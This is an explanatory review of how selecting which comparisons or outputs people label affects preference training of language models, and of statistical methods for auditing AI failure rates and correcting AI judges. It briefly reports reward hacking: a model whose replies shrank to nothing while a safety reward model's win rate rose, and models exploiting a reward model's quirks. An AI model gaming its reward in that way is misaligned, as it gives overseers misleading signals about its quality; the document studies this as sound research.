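Choosing which comparisons to label can reduce the number needed to train a language model, but the result depends heavily on the selection rule and on where the replies come from. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, found that 5,000 to 10,000 selected comparisons worked better than 60,000 random ones. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent advantage over random selection, and their selection rule made each training cycle take about 20 times as long. AI judges supplied the labels in both studies, so neither shows how much time human annotators would save.

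### How a comparison trains a model

In a preference comparison, a person reads two replies to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, which gives every reply a score. The usual assumption is that only the difference between the two scores matters. If reply A has the score $r_A$ and reply B has the score $r_B$, the chance that a person prefers A is

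$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

| Difference in score | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that people prefer A | 50% | 62% | 73% | 88% | 95% |

Training adjusts the scores until the formula predicts people's choices as well as possible. The developers then train the language model to write replies that score highly. The whole process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

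Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. It uses the same formula but takes the score from the language model itself:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the model in training writes reply $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is the same probability for a frozen copy from before training, and $\beta$ is a constant. A reply has a high score if training has made it more likely. Each label makes the preferred reply more likely relative to the rejected one, and the size of the change is proportional to $1 - P$, where $P$ is the probability the model had given to the person preferring that reply. A label changes the model about a tenth as much when $P$ is 95% as when it is 50%.

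When two replies have equal scores, $P$ is 50%, so ordinary uncertainty sampling would pick near-ties. Under the formula, the information one label gives about the difference in scores is $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 for a tie and 0.09 for a pair with a 90% favourite. Near-ties are therefore useful for measuring small differences in quality. They are less useful for improving a language model's replies, because it hardly matters which of two equally good replies the model learns to write. If people split evenly, their labels also push the model in opposite directions and largely cancel out.

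A reward model may also predict 50% simply because it has seen nothing like the two replies before. Query by committee, here with several reward models, helps to tell these cases apart. Suppose two reward models both give reply A a 50% chance against reply B, while for another pair one gives 90% and the other 10%. The average is 50% each time, but only in the second case do the models disagree. A common measure of this disagreement is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions:

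$$U = H(\bar{P}) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(P_k)$$

The first pair scores 0 bits because it is a real tie, and a label won't change that. The second scores 0.53 bits because a label can show which reward model is wrong about it.

### Are close comparisons slow and noisy for people?

If the formula is right, close comparisons are noisy by definition. When 55% of people prefer reply A, a majority vote must include roughly 270 raters to favour A 95% of the time, whereas three raters are enough to favour A 97% of the time when 90% of people prefer it.

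Preference data are noisy overall. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) cites agreement rates between labellers of 60% to 75%, compared with 50% by chance. If every pair were equally hard, each labeller would pick the more popular reply 72% to 85% of the time. These rates cover whole datasets, so they don't show how much lower agreement is on close pairs.

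There is less evidence on whether chosen comparisons take people longer to judge. In the football trial by Löffler and colleagues, people answered chosen questions about as quickly as random ones, but the rule for choosing questions was designed to avoid ambiguous ones. When people compare written replies, the length of the replies may affect the time more than how close the choice is. Suppose a person reads 250 words a minute and needs 10 seconds to decide on a clear pair and 40 seconds on a close one. Two 250-word replies then take 130 seconds if the choice is clear and 160 if it is close. If the replies are twice as long, even a clear choice takes 250 seconds.

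*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes an experiment that selects the prompts on which several AI judges disagree most and removes near-ties before training. It warns that the selected prompts or their replies may be longer. Selecting by disagreement could therefore increase reading time, as least-confidence selection did by favouring long sentences.

### From video clips to summaries

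In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human comparisons to train simulated robots and programs that played Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of one or two seconds each, then chose the better one, called them equally good, or said that they could not compare them. The researchers trained three reward models on different resamples of the answers, generated ten times as many pairs as they needed, and showed the contractors the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most.

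This rule had mixed results, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. The test simulated human answers using each task's true score, with 700 labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. Christiano and colleagues called their rule a crude approximation and thought it would be better to estimate how useful each answer would be.

The timing of the comparisons made a clear difference. When they were all collected at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In the table tennis game Pong, this sometimes produced a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on endlessly. Collecting comparisons throughout training let people correct such behaviour as it appeared.

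Christiano and colleagues also measured human time. Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison on average, and a whole task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours. The researchers themselves taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. They also used how quickly people answered to decide how long the clips should be. People spent much of their time on very short clips working out what was happening, while the time they spent on longer clips grew in proportion to the length. The researchers chose the shortest clips for which this proportion held.

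They also compared human labels with simulated ones, which few later studies have done. On the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to about equally useful, except on one task where they were more useful. On the games, human labels often did only as well as a set of simulated labels 40% smaller. Possible reasons include mistakes, differences between contractors and uneven working speed. A selection rule that works well with a simulated judge may therefore work less well with people.

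Melo and colleagues later applied selection by disagreement to language. They replayed about 93,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts that people had already judged. An earlier attempt by Gleave and Irving had found no benefit over random selection. Melo and colleagues put this down partly to batches full of similar examples. Their method, BAL-PM, adds a bonus for prompts unlike those already chosen and updates the bonus after every pick:

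$$\text{score} = U + \beta \times \text{variety of the chosen prompts}$$

BAL-PM needed about 33% fewer labels than random selection to predict people's choices equally well on other Reddit summaries, and about 68% fewer on summaries of news articles. In both cases it selected only Reddit comparisons, and the news summaries were used only to test it on unfamiliar text.

These are savings in real human labels, but the replay did not measure how long people spent on the selected comparisons. It also used the labels to train a model to predict preferences, not to train a language model to write better summaries. The learning curves were fairly flat, so a small improvement in predictions corresponds to a large saving in labels. On the Reddit test, the average log loss lay roughly between 0.61 and 0.63, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

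### Convincing wrong solutions

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) selected whole solutions to mathematics problems rather than pairs of replies. People marked each step as correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and these labels trained a reward model to judge individual steps. To avoid spending people's time on solutions with obvious mistakes, the researchers showed them solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that had a wrong final answer. The reward model must have been mistaken about at least one step in each of these solutions.

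People supplied about 800,000 step labels this way, on 75,000 solutions. The project had no comparison group with random solutions, because labelling one would have been too expensive. The paper's best-known result on selection, that it made the labels about 2.6 times as useful, comes from a separate simulation in which a large reward model did the labelling:

1. A small reward model learned from one solution per problem.
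2. It scored 1,000 other solutions to each problem.
3. The researchers selected a set for each problem, made up of 80% convincing wrong solutions and 20% of the most convincing remaining ones, right or wrong.
4. The large reward model labelled the selected solutions, and new small models learned from its labels.

Lightman and colleagues got the figure of 2.6 by comparing the slopes of the learning curves with and without selection. The largest selected set, with 200 solutions per problem, fell slightly below the trend, perhaps because it included a fifth of the pool. They also tried retraining the selection model as labels came in, but the process became unstable for reasons they could not find, and the results were no better.

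Selection would save human time only if checking a selected solution took less than 2.6 times as long as checking a random one. A convincing mistake is probably harder to spot, but the reward model needs labels only up to the first wrong step, so a checker can stop there instead of reading to the end, as a correct solution requires. Because the labels came from the large reward model, they can't show which effect is stronger.

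The method also relies on known answers, which let Lightman and colleagues identify wrong solutions to mathematics problems automatically. Someone who oversees an AI system's advice or research often has nothing to check it against, and would have to find the wrong answers before selecting the convincing ones.

### Large quality gaps

Melikidze and colleagues tested nine ways of choosing which two replies to compare. For each prompt, 30 openly available models from 12 families wrote replies, and a group of reward models estimated each reply's quality and the uncertainty of that estimate. A language model judge then scored the selected replies for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions.

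They used each dataset to train a language model with DPO and, separately, a new reward model. The table gives gains over the starting model in percentage points. The DPO column averages four tests, covering mathematics, following instructions, truthfulness and general quality. The researchers estimate that differences below 0.8 points in the DPO column and 2 points in the reward model column could be due to chance.

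| Which two replies to compare | After DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | +4.6 | +27.8 |
| The pair with the most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | +1.6 | +29.7 |
| Two that could each be the best (DTS) | +2.3 | +22.4 |
| One likely to be the best and one likely to be the worst (DRTS) | +12.7 | +31.2 |
| The largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +12.0 | +33.9 |
| One from a large model and one from a small model of the same family (DeltaQwen) | +13.7 | +10.0 |

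Choosing pairs of replies that might both be excellent worked worse than choosing pairs at random. The replies were good, but too similar in quality for the model to learn much from comparing them. Choosing pairs by uncertainty worked poorly for DPO, but about as well as random selection for the reward model. This fits the statistical argument that close comparisons are more useful for measuring quality than for improving replies.

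The method in the last row used no judge. It assumed that the larger model's reply was better, and it gave the best DPO result. Much of its lead came from one test, AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares replies. The method did badly for the reward model and with two alternatives to DPO. Still, if choosing the larger model's reply can replace every label, a project meant only to improve a model on common tasks may not need people to compare replies.

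Comparisons with a clear difference in quality would probably suit human raters too, since people should judge them faster and disagree less. But a person's answer adds less when it is easier to predict. Large differences are useful for training partly because an AI judge can label them reliably, so people may be more useful for other comparisons.

### Gradients, and a rule that often failed

*ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) used a different rule and also found gains. In each round, the language model being trained wrote three replies to each of 1,000 prompts, which gave 3,000 possible pairs. The program calculated how the model's parameters would change if trained on each pair, then selected 50 pairs whose changes were large and unlike those of earlier choices. Across three models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, this generally led to better summaries and long answers to questions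 than random selection.

The same reward model supplied the labels and graded the final replies, so a language model could score well by learning that reward model's quirks, even though Lin and colleagues chose reward models trained on real human preferences. The paper notes that selection rules tend to perform alike when the data are very noisy or the models are larger. In one of its tests, the advantage had disappeared by the last round. Human agreement is only 60% to 75%, so noise could reduce the gain considerably.

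Lin and colleagues also tested an older rule, from Muldrew and colleagues (2024), that selects comparisons with large differences in the model's own scores. It did well on one model but worse than random selection on Llama-2. Lin and colleagues think the rule helped at first because the model's scores were often wrong and the labels corrected them. Later the scores were usually right, so the selected labels mostly confirmed them. The DPO update formula supports this explanation, since a label that confirms a confident prediction changes the model very little.

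Oh and colleagues tested a rule of this type in more depth. The rule picks the prompts on which the model's replies are least predictable, then the pairs of replies with the largest difference in DPO score. They used online DPO, in which the model being trained keeps writing new replies. They tested four models of up to 7 billion parameters, with several reward models and versions of GPT-5 as judges.

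The main measure was the win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge preferred the trained model's reply to the starting model's. On harmlessness, there were 12 combinations of model and judge, each with three runs. Selection had the higher average win rate in six and random pairs in the other six. With GPT-5-mini, the most capable judge in this group, random pairs won with all three models:

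| Win rate with GPT-5-mini as judge | Random pairs | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Gemma-2B | 68.5% | 65.1% |

Selection did seem to prevent some training runs from collapsing. With a safety reward model as judge, Gemma-2B lost an average of 9.6 points on general tests of knowledge and reasoning when trained on random pairs, but almost nothing when trained on selected pairs. The three random runs varied so widely that one or two of them had probably collapsed. Oh and colleagues describe the gap as far smaller for the other models, but in their table Llama-3.2-3B with the weakest judge lost 11.5 points with random pairs and 0.9 with selected ones.

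### Why the results differ

Large gaps worked well for Melikidze and colleagues but not for Oh and colleagues, although "gap" meant something different in each study.

| | Who wrote the replies | Pairs selected | Judge | Compared with random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 different models | Large gap predicted by separate reward models | Language model | Better |
| Lin and colleagues | The model in training | Large effect on the model, unlike earlier pairs | Reward model | Better |
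| Oh and colleagues | The model in training | Unpredictable prompts, then a large gap in DPO score | Reward models and GPT-5 | No consistent difference |

When the replies come from 30 models of very different ability, a large predicted gap usually means that one reply is much better. DPO training then starts from a model that has not yet learned any of these preferences, so every label can have a substantial effect. Replies that all come from the model in training are likely to be closer in quality, and a large gap in their DPO scores mainly means that the model already strongly favours one of them.

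The random baseline was also different in each study. In online DPO, random pairs come from the current model, so they show its current mistakes. Oh and colleagues suggest that this already makes random pairs informative, so selection can add little. They tested only one selection rule, and larger models might behave differently.

The choice of judge also affects the results. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, the average length of Gemma-2B's replies fell from 206 characters to nothing, while its win rate, as judged by the safety reward model, rose above 70%. The reward model was in effect rewarding empty replies, which a person comparing the replies would have noticed quickly.

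Selection increased computing time 20-fold, from 9 to 181 seconds per cycle. That is a large difference when an AI judge answers almost immediately. But if people made 64 comparisons per cycle at one minute each, waiting an extra 172 seconds would add only about 4.5% to their time. Selection would then save time overall if it reduced the number of comparisons needed by more than about 5%, even if people did nothing while the program ran.

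The largest claimed saving in labels comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), in which a Google DeepMind team used fewer than 20,000 labels to match a model trained on 200,000. Their method chooses informative comparisons, but it also changes the training signal and updates the language model and the reward model as labels arrive, so the saving cannot be attributed to selection alone. The 200,000-label model also used labels collected in advance, a method that had already worked badly for Christiano and colleagues. By extrapolation, the researchers expect a thousandfold saving with a million labels.

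### Which comparisons should go to people?

Instead of leaving the unselected comparisons out, a project can have an AI judge label them. Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, divide prompts between a costly judge and a cheaper group of reward models that learns from the costly judge's answers:

1. The current language model writes 20 replies to each prompt.
2. Each reward model in the group votes for the reply it rates highest.
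3. Prompts with the most divided votes go to the costly judge, and the rest get labels from the reward models.
4. The program drops near-ties, which it defines as pairs where the predicted chance of either reply winning averages between roughly 29% and 71%.

The language model learns from both the costly judge's labels and the reward models' labels, but the reward models learn only from the judge's, so that they don't train on their own mistakes. On a standard test of following instructions, the method scored slightly higher than its closest competitor with one small model, 15.3% against 14.2%, and used 31,500 of the judge's labels instead of 45,300. With an 8-billion-parameter model, both scored 44.4%, but the method used 18,300 of the judge's labels and the competitor used 27,300. Both did better than ordinary online DPO, which used even more of the judge's labels.

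Singhal and colleagues also tried picking the same share of prompts for the costly judge at random. Random selection gave a lower average win rate at every budget they compared, so choosing the prompts helped. Dropping near-ties helped only a little. The costly judge was a reward model that always gave the same answer to the same comparison, so the experiment left out human time and inconsistency.

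Miranda and colleagues divided the labels between humans and AI differently in *Hybrid Preferences* (2025). According to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026), their method predicts how well a reward model would perform with various mixtures of the two, then chooses the most promising mixture. They tested the method on reward models and on picking the best of several replies, but not on training a language model.

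*Who Should We Listen to More?* also considers whose preferences the labels represent. It has people label a limited number of selected comparisons, uses AI labels for the rest, and measures how well the result serves each of several personas with different preferences. If the AI judge's preferences are closer to one group's than another's, sending a comparison to people may matter more for the second group.

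All these methods assume that a person's answer is better than the AI's. That makes sense when the goal is to learn what people like, but not always when a question has a correct answer. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested this assumption with 416 people and 3,957 questions related to AI safety, such as whether a model was lying or an agent's plan was unsafe. Each question had a reference answer, and three people answered it.

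The human majority was right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's model Sonnet on 65.3%. People were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7%, so always picking the right source would have raised accuracy to 78.0%. But people were wrong and Sonnet right on 15.5%. Suppose $q$ is the chance that Sonnet is wrong about a question. If people's accuracy depends only on whether Sonnet is right, asking them improves the answer on average when

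$$\frac{12.7}{34.7}\,q > \frac{15.5}{65.3}\,(1-q), \qquad \text{so} \qquad q > 0.39$$

Sonnet was wrong on 35% of questions overall, so the program would have to find questions on which Sonnet's error rate was higher. Shi and colleagues tried many ways of using the confidence of people and models to find them. Even when they picked the best rule for each setup after seeing the test results, accuracy was on average 0.3 points lower than with the better single source. A likely reason is that, as with uncertain text, questions a model is unsure about are often hard for people too.

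People still contributed something that a second AI model did not, because their mistakes overlapped less with either model's than the two models' mistakes did with each other. Much of this benefit disappeared when people saw AI suggestions first. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, the human majority was right 36.7% of the time without help and 20.6% after seeing three possible answers from Sonnet.

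Shi and colleagues timed people on each question. Some forms of help slowed them considerably, but the extra time did not consistently make their answers more accurate.

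## Can labels chosen by a model show how often it fails?

Labels chosen by a model can show how often it fails only if every output had a known chance of selection and the calculation corrects for those chances. Without the correction, labels from uncertainty sampling usually overstate the error rate, and they leave out most of the model's confident errors.

Suppose a model has sorted 10,000 texts into categories. It is confident about 9,000 of them and gets 180 of those wrong. It is unsure about the other 1,000 and gets 300 wrong. Its overall error rate is 4.8%, but people who check only the 1,000 uncertain texts will find an error rate of 30% and miss the 180 mistakes in the other 9,000.

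Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, measured the first of these effects in a simulation. They estimated a trained neural network's average loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, from images of handwritten digits that active learning had selected. The plain average overstated the loss, but on pictures of clothing the bias was small. Of 15 widely cited papers on active learning for images, two mentioned this bias and none corrected it.

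### Errors that a model makes with confidence

Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011), in *Beat the Machine*, studied a program that looks for web pages containing hate speech so that advertisers can avoid them. Fewer than one page in 1,000 contains any. Suppose the program classifies 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones correctly. Among 20,000 random pages, about 20 will contain hate speech, and the program will miss one. Reviewers would have to read all 20,000 pages to find it, and they would also find about 1,000 harmless pages that the program wrongly flagged.

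Uncertainty sampling finds errors faster, but mostly errors on items the model was unsure about. Attenberg and colleagues call confident errors "unknown unknowns", and they paid crowd workers to search the web for examples.

The researchers redesigned the task several times. At first, workers waited minutes or hours to learn whether the program had misclassified a page. Once they could see the result immediately, they mostly submitted harmless pages that the program had flagged as offensive, which were easier to find. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the program was wrong. The researchers then split the task in two, one part for offensive pages that the program had missed and the other for harmless pages that it had flagged. They also paid more, up to 50 cents, for errors the program had made with higher confidence.

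For comparison, reviewers checked pages chosen at random, spread evenly over the range of the program's confidence scores. This is a common way to look for errors because it includes many more uncertain pages than a plain random sample.

| Share of pages with an error | Random pages, spread over confidence scores | Pages that workers submitted |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |
| Adult content | 16% | Over 25% |

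In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the program had rated an offensive page as harmless with 100% confidence. Most errors in the random sample were near misses.

The comparison counts pages and leaves out the time workers spent searching. Workers saw how the program had classified a page before submitting it, so they could drop the pages it got right. The comparison still shows that people can find errors that sampling by confidence tends to miss. The workers had found whole types of page that the program misjudged, not just isolated ones. A new classifier trained on some of these errors could classify the others fairly well, but it did poorly on the errors from the random sample.

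Later researchers have tried to guide the search for confident errors. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) divided the examples into groups and labelled more from the groups where these errors turned up. Vandenhof and Law (2019) summarised a model's confident predictions as simple rules and asked crowd workers for cases that broke them. In 2021, Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning* invited the public to look for confident errors in existing test collections.

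None of these searches gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how likely the searchers were to find each error. If workers submit 27 bad pages out of 100, the program might fail on one page in 20 or one in 20,000.

### Weighting each label by its chance of selection

To estimate a rate, reviewers need an audit sample, a set of outputs drawn with known probabilities. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability of selecting output $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the output is a failure and 0 if it is not. The estimated number of failures in the whole collection is

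$$\hat{F} = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{reviewed}} \frac{y_i}{\pi_i}$$

An output that had a 1-in-18 chance of being selected counts as 18 outputs. In the example of 10,000 texts, people could check a random 500 of the 1,000 uncertain texts and a random 500 of the 9,000 confident ones. They would find about 150 errors in the first group, each weighted by 2, and about 10 in the second, each weighted by 18. The estimate is 300 + 180 = 480 errors, or 4.8%, which is the correct rate.

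Weighting can correct for how outputs were selected only if every output had some chance of selection. A rule that always takes the most uncertain outputs gives the others no chance. Farquhar and colleagues describe an easy change to such a rule. With a small fixed probability, the program picks at random from the whole pool instead of following the rule.

In active learning, the chances also change as the pool shrinks and the model learns. For a pool of $N$ examples and a total of $M$ labels, Farquhar and colleagues give the $m$-th label the weight

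$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

Here $q_m$ is the rule's probability of picking that example from those still unlabelled. Under random selection, every weight is 1. With a pool of 1,000 and a budget of 100 labels, the first example picked has a weight of 0.28 if it was five times as likely to be picked as under random selection, and 4.6 if it was a fifth as likely.

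These weights removed the bias in the simulations. They also improved training for linear regression, but made neural networks slightly worse or left them about the same. Farquhar and colleagues explain that a neural network fits its training examples too closely, which makes its error look too small, while hard examples make the error look too large. These two biases partly cancel, and the weights remove only the second. The weights may therefore be useful for measuring a neural network's error but not for training the network.

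Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, also use the model's predictions for the outputs that nobody reviews. If $f(x_i)$ is the prediction for output $i$ and $\xi_i$ is 1 for reviewed outputs and 0 for the rest, the estimated average over $n$ outputs is

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(f(x_i) + \bigl(y_i - f(x_i)\bigr)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi_i}\right)$$

The formula starts from the model's own predictions and corrects them with the errors that reviewers find. It is right on average even if the predictions are poor, but good predictions make it more precise. Its variance is

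$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(y) + \mathbb{E}\left[(y-f)^2\left(\frac{1}{\pi}-1\right)\right]\right)$$

The last term is large when the model makes a big error on an output that was unlikely to be reviewed. The best rule therefore makes the chance of review proportional to the model's typical error size on similar outputs. In replays of existing data, including a survey of American voters, the method needed up to 80% fewer labels, or slightly fewer still, than random sampling without predictions. Part of that saving comes from using predictions rather than from how the outputs are selected.

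Confident errors can still ruin the estimate, because nobody knows the size of the model's errors in advance. If an output has only one chance in 10,000 of review because the model is almost sure about it, a failure found there counts as 10,000. Zrnic and Candès guard against this by mixing their rule with random selection. If reviewers can check 2% of the outputs and half of those are chosen at random, every output has at least a 1% chance of review, and no failure counts for more than 100.

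*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) keeps the same formula and tunes the selection rule. *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026) addresses a practical drawback of the original method, which meets its budget only on average.

### Finding failures and counting them

Suppose an AI system has produced 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are failures. A filter flags 1,000 outputs, and 50 of these are failures. Reviewers who check every flagged output will find one failure per 20 outputs, compared with one per 1,000 on average in a random sample.

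The failure rate among the flagged outputs is 5%, which is 50 times the true rate of 0.1%. Dividing the 50 known failures by all 100,000 outputs gives 0.05%, half the true rate, because labels on the flagged outputs don't reveal the other 50 failures.

The reviewers therefore also check a random 1,000 of the 99,000 unflagged outputs. This sample will contain about 0.5 failures on average, and 60% of the time it will contain none. Finding none does not mean that there are none. At 95% confidence, the highest failure rate $p$ that fits the result satisfies

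$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{1000}$$

That leaves room for about 300 missed failures, and the total could be anywhere from 50 to about 350.

Each failure in the sample counts as 99 failures, because each unflagged output had a 1 in 99 chance of review. The estimated total is 50 if the sample contains no failures, 149 if it contains one and 248 if it contains two. These estimates average to the correct total of 100 over many samples, but no single sample gives an estimate close to 100.

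Reviewers can use their time to find failures or to estimate how many there are. The table compares three ways to use 2,000 reviews. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimated number of failures and the true number, which is 100.

| Outputs reviewed | Failures found, on average | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random from the whole collection | 2 | 70 |
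| All 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged | 50.5 | 70 |
| 180 flagged and 1,820 unflagged | 9.9 | 54 |

Checking every flagged output finds 25 times as many failures as random review, but the estimate of the total is no more precise. Almost all the uncertainty is about the unflagged outputs, and reviewers check only half as many of those as they do under random review. The last plan follows Zrnic and Candès's rule, which here makes a flagged output about ten times as likely to be reviewed as an unflagged one. It gives the best estimate but misses 41 of the failures that the filter flagged.

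Even a standard error of 54 is large for a total of 100. To reduce it to 10, reviewers would have to read about 33,000 unflagged outputs after checking all the flagged ones. At ten minutes each, the unflagged outputs alone would take 5,500 hours. An audit of ordinary size can often show that failures are rare, but it can't measure their rate precisely.

### Checking an AI judge with a few human labels

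An AI judge can assess every output, and human labels on a small random sample can then correct its mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) bases the correction on two rates: $q_1$, the share of good answers that the judge passes, and $q_0$, the share of bad answers that it fails. If $\theta$ is the true share of good answers, the judge will pass a share $p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$, and therefore

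$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also describes a simpler correction, called prediction-powered inference. It takes the judge's pass rate and subtracts the judge's average error on the answers that people have labelled. This is the formula of Zrnic and Candès with the same chance of review for every answer. If the judge assesses $n$ answers, people label another $m$, and the judge gets a share $e$ of answers wrong, the variance is

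$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{e - (\theta - p)^2}{m}$$

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People label another 400, and the judge wrongly passes 12% of those 400 and wrongly fails 4%. The corrected pass rate is 80 − 12 + 4 = 72%, with a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. The 400 human labels alone would give a standard error of 2.2 points, so using the judge improves precision as much as adding about 100 human labels. If the judge were wrong on only 5% of answers, wrongly passing 4% and wrongly failing 1%, the corrected estimate would be as precise as one from about 1,400 human labels alone.

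The judge must be far more accurate when failures are rare. With many judged answers, this correction helps only when $e - (\theta-p)^2$ is smaller than $\theta(1-\theta)$. At a pass rate of 72%, a judge can be wrong on about a fifth of answers and still help. At a failure rate of 0.1%, it can be wrong on only about one output in 1,000. The filter in the previous example made 950 false alarms and missed 50 failures, so it was wrong on one output in 100. Using it as the judge would make the variance about ten times as large as using the human labels alone. Giving its verdicts less weight would avoid this increase, but would save only about 2% of the human labels.

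The correction based on $q_1$ and $q_0$ also works poorly here, because 400 random outputs would contain 0.4 failures on average, far too few to measure how many failures the judge catches. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the failure rate together with the judge's error rates, and constrains the estimates. Constraints can make up for scarce labels, but the result then depends on whether the constraints are right.

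All these methods treat the human label as the truth, so reviewers should label an answer before they see the judge's verdict. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* also assumes that reviewers agree or the project has a fixed way of settling disagreements.

### When there is no answer key

Experts may disagree a great deal when nobody can look up the right answer. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study from Anthropic, ten AI safety researchers judged 135 research proposals written by the model Claude Opus 4.6, three for each of 45 research questions. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

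The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched that of a researcher from the other pair. Guessing would produce a match 50% of the time.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not increase agreement among the researchers overall. They clearly agreed only on the preferences they held with strong confidence after discussion, and this result comes from 65 comparisons.

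For their benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals on which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored the proposals at least two points apart. After limiting how often any proposal could appear, they had 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would agree with these labels 77% of the time. For this estimate, they drew a score for each proposal at random from the two researchers in the other pair, and checked whether the proposal with the higher score was also the one labeled as better. They also report a more common comparison, which uses only researchers who scored both proposals and gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

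The 77% figure applies only to clear cases, because the filter selected pairs on which experts were likely to agree. That is reasonable for a benchmark, which needs labels that people can defend, but it would be a mistake to report 77% as the rate at which safety researchers agree on safety proposals in general.

Agreement of 77% also limits what the benchmark can measure. If all the pairs were equally clear and the researchers judged independently, each would side with the majority about 87% of the time, so a model that always gave the majority's answer would score only about 87%. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, with a margin of error of about ten points, and the other models' scores were within the range expected from guessing. A judge that is wrong on 40% of evenly balanced pairs would make the simple correction less precise than human labels alone.

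The labels were expensive. Each researcher spent 90 minutes scoring and 60 minutes discussing every group of five questions, which comes to 90 hours in total, or about an hour for each pair in the benchmark. A reader commenting on *TASTE* at the online forum LessWrong worked out that this was only about ten minutes per proposal, and doubted that it was enough for a considered opinion. The recorded discussions partly support this objection:

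| Cause of disagreement | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about what would work | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher did not know of earlier work | 9% |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal answered the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

More time, clearer writing or better instructions might resolve the misreadings, gaps in knowledge and unclear cases, which make up 37% of the total, but would not settle differences over what matters.

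Running the experiments can sometimes settle disagreements about what would work. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) scores research judgement this way. In eight AI research tasks, a model designs experiments, a separate coding agent runs them, and the score depends on how much computing the model needs to match the best human expert. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. This result is compatible with the low scores on *TASTE*, because designing experiments for a given problem is a different skill from choosing between proposals. Some safety proposals cannot be tested this way because they concern the behaviour of AI systems that do not exist yet.

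### When to label an item more than once

Attenberg and colleagues note that web pages often need more than one label, and cite *Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008). Whether a second label is worth paying for depends on what the labels are for.

If a project has to decide about a particular output, more reviewers usually help. Majority voting among three independent reviewers raises accuracy from 80% to 90% when each reviewer is right 80% of the time, but only from 60% to 65% when each is right 60% of the time.

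To estimate an average, it is usually better to label more outputs once. Let $A$ be the variance in true quality between outputs and $B$ the variance between reviewers of the same output. With $R$ labels in total and $k$ labels per output, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{kA + B}{R}$$

This is smallest when $k$ is 1. The argument assumes that each label costs the same and that reviewers' mistakes cancel out, which they may do for quality scores but not for rare failures. Suppose reviewers wrongly report a failure in 1% of good outputs. In the audit of 1,000 unflagged outputs, they would report about ten false failures and 0.5 real ones. Each report has a weight of 99, so the false ones would add almost 1,000 failures to the estimate, when the true total is 100.

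A second reviewer could check just the reported failures, which would add only about 1% to the work. If the second reviewer makes independent mistakes at the same rate, the number of good outputs wrongly reported as failures falls to about ten. To find failures that the first reviewer missed, someone would also have to recheck some of the outputs marked as good.

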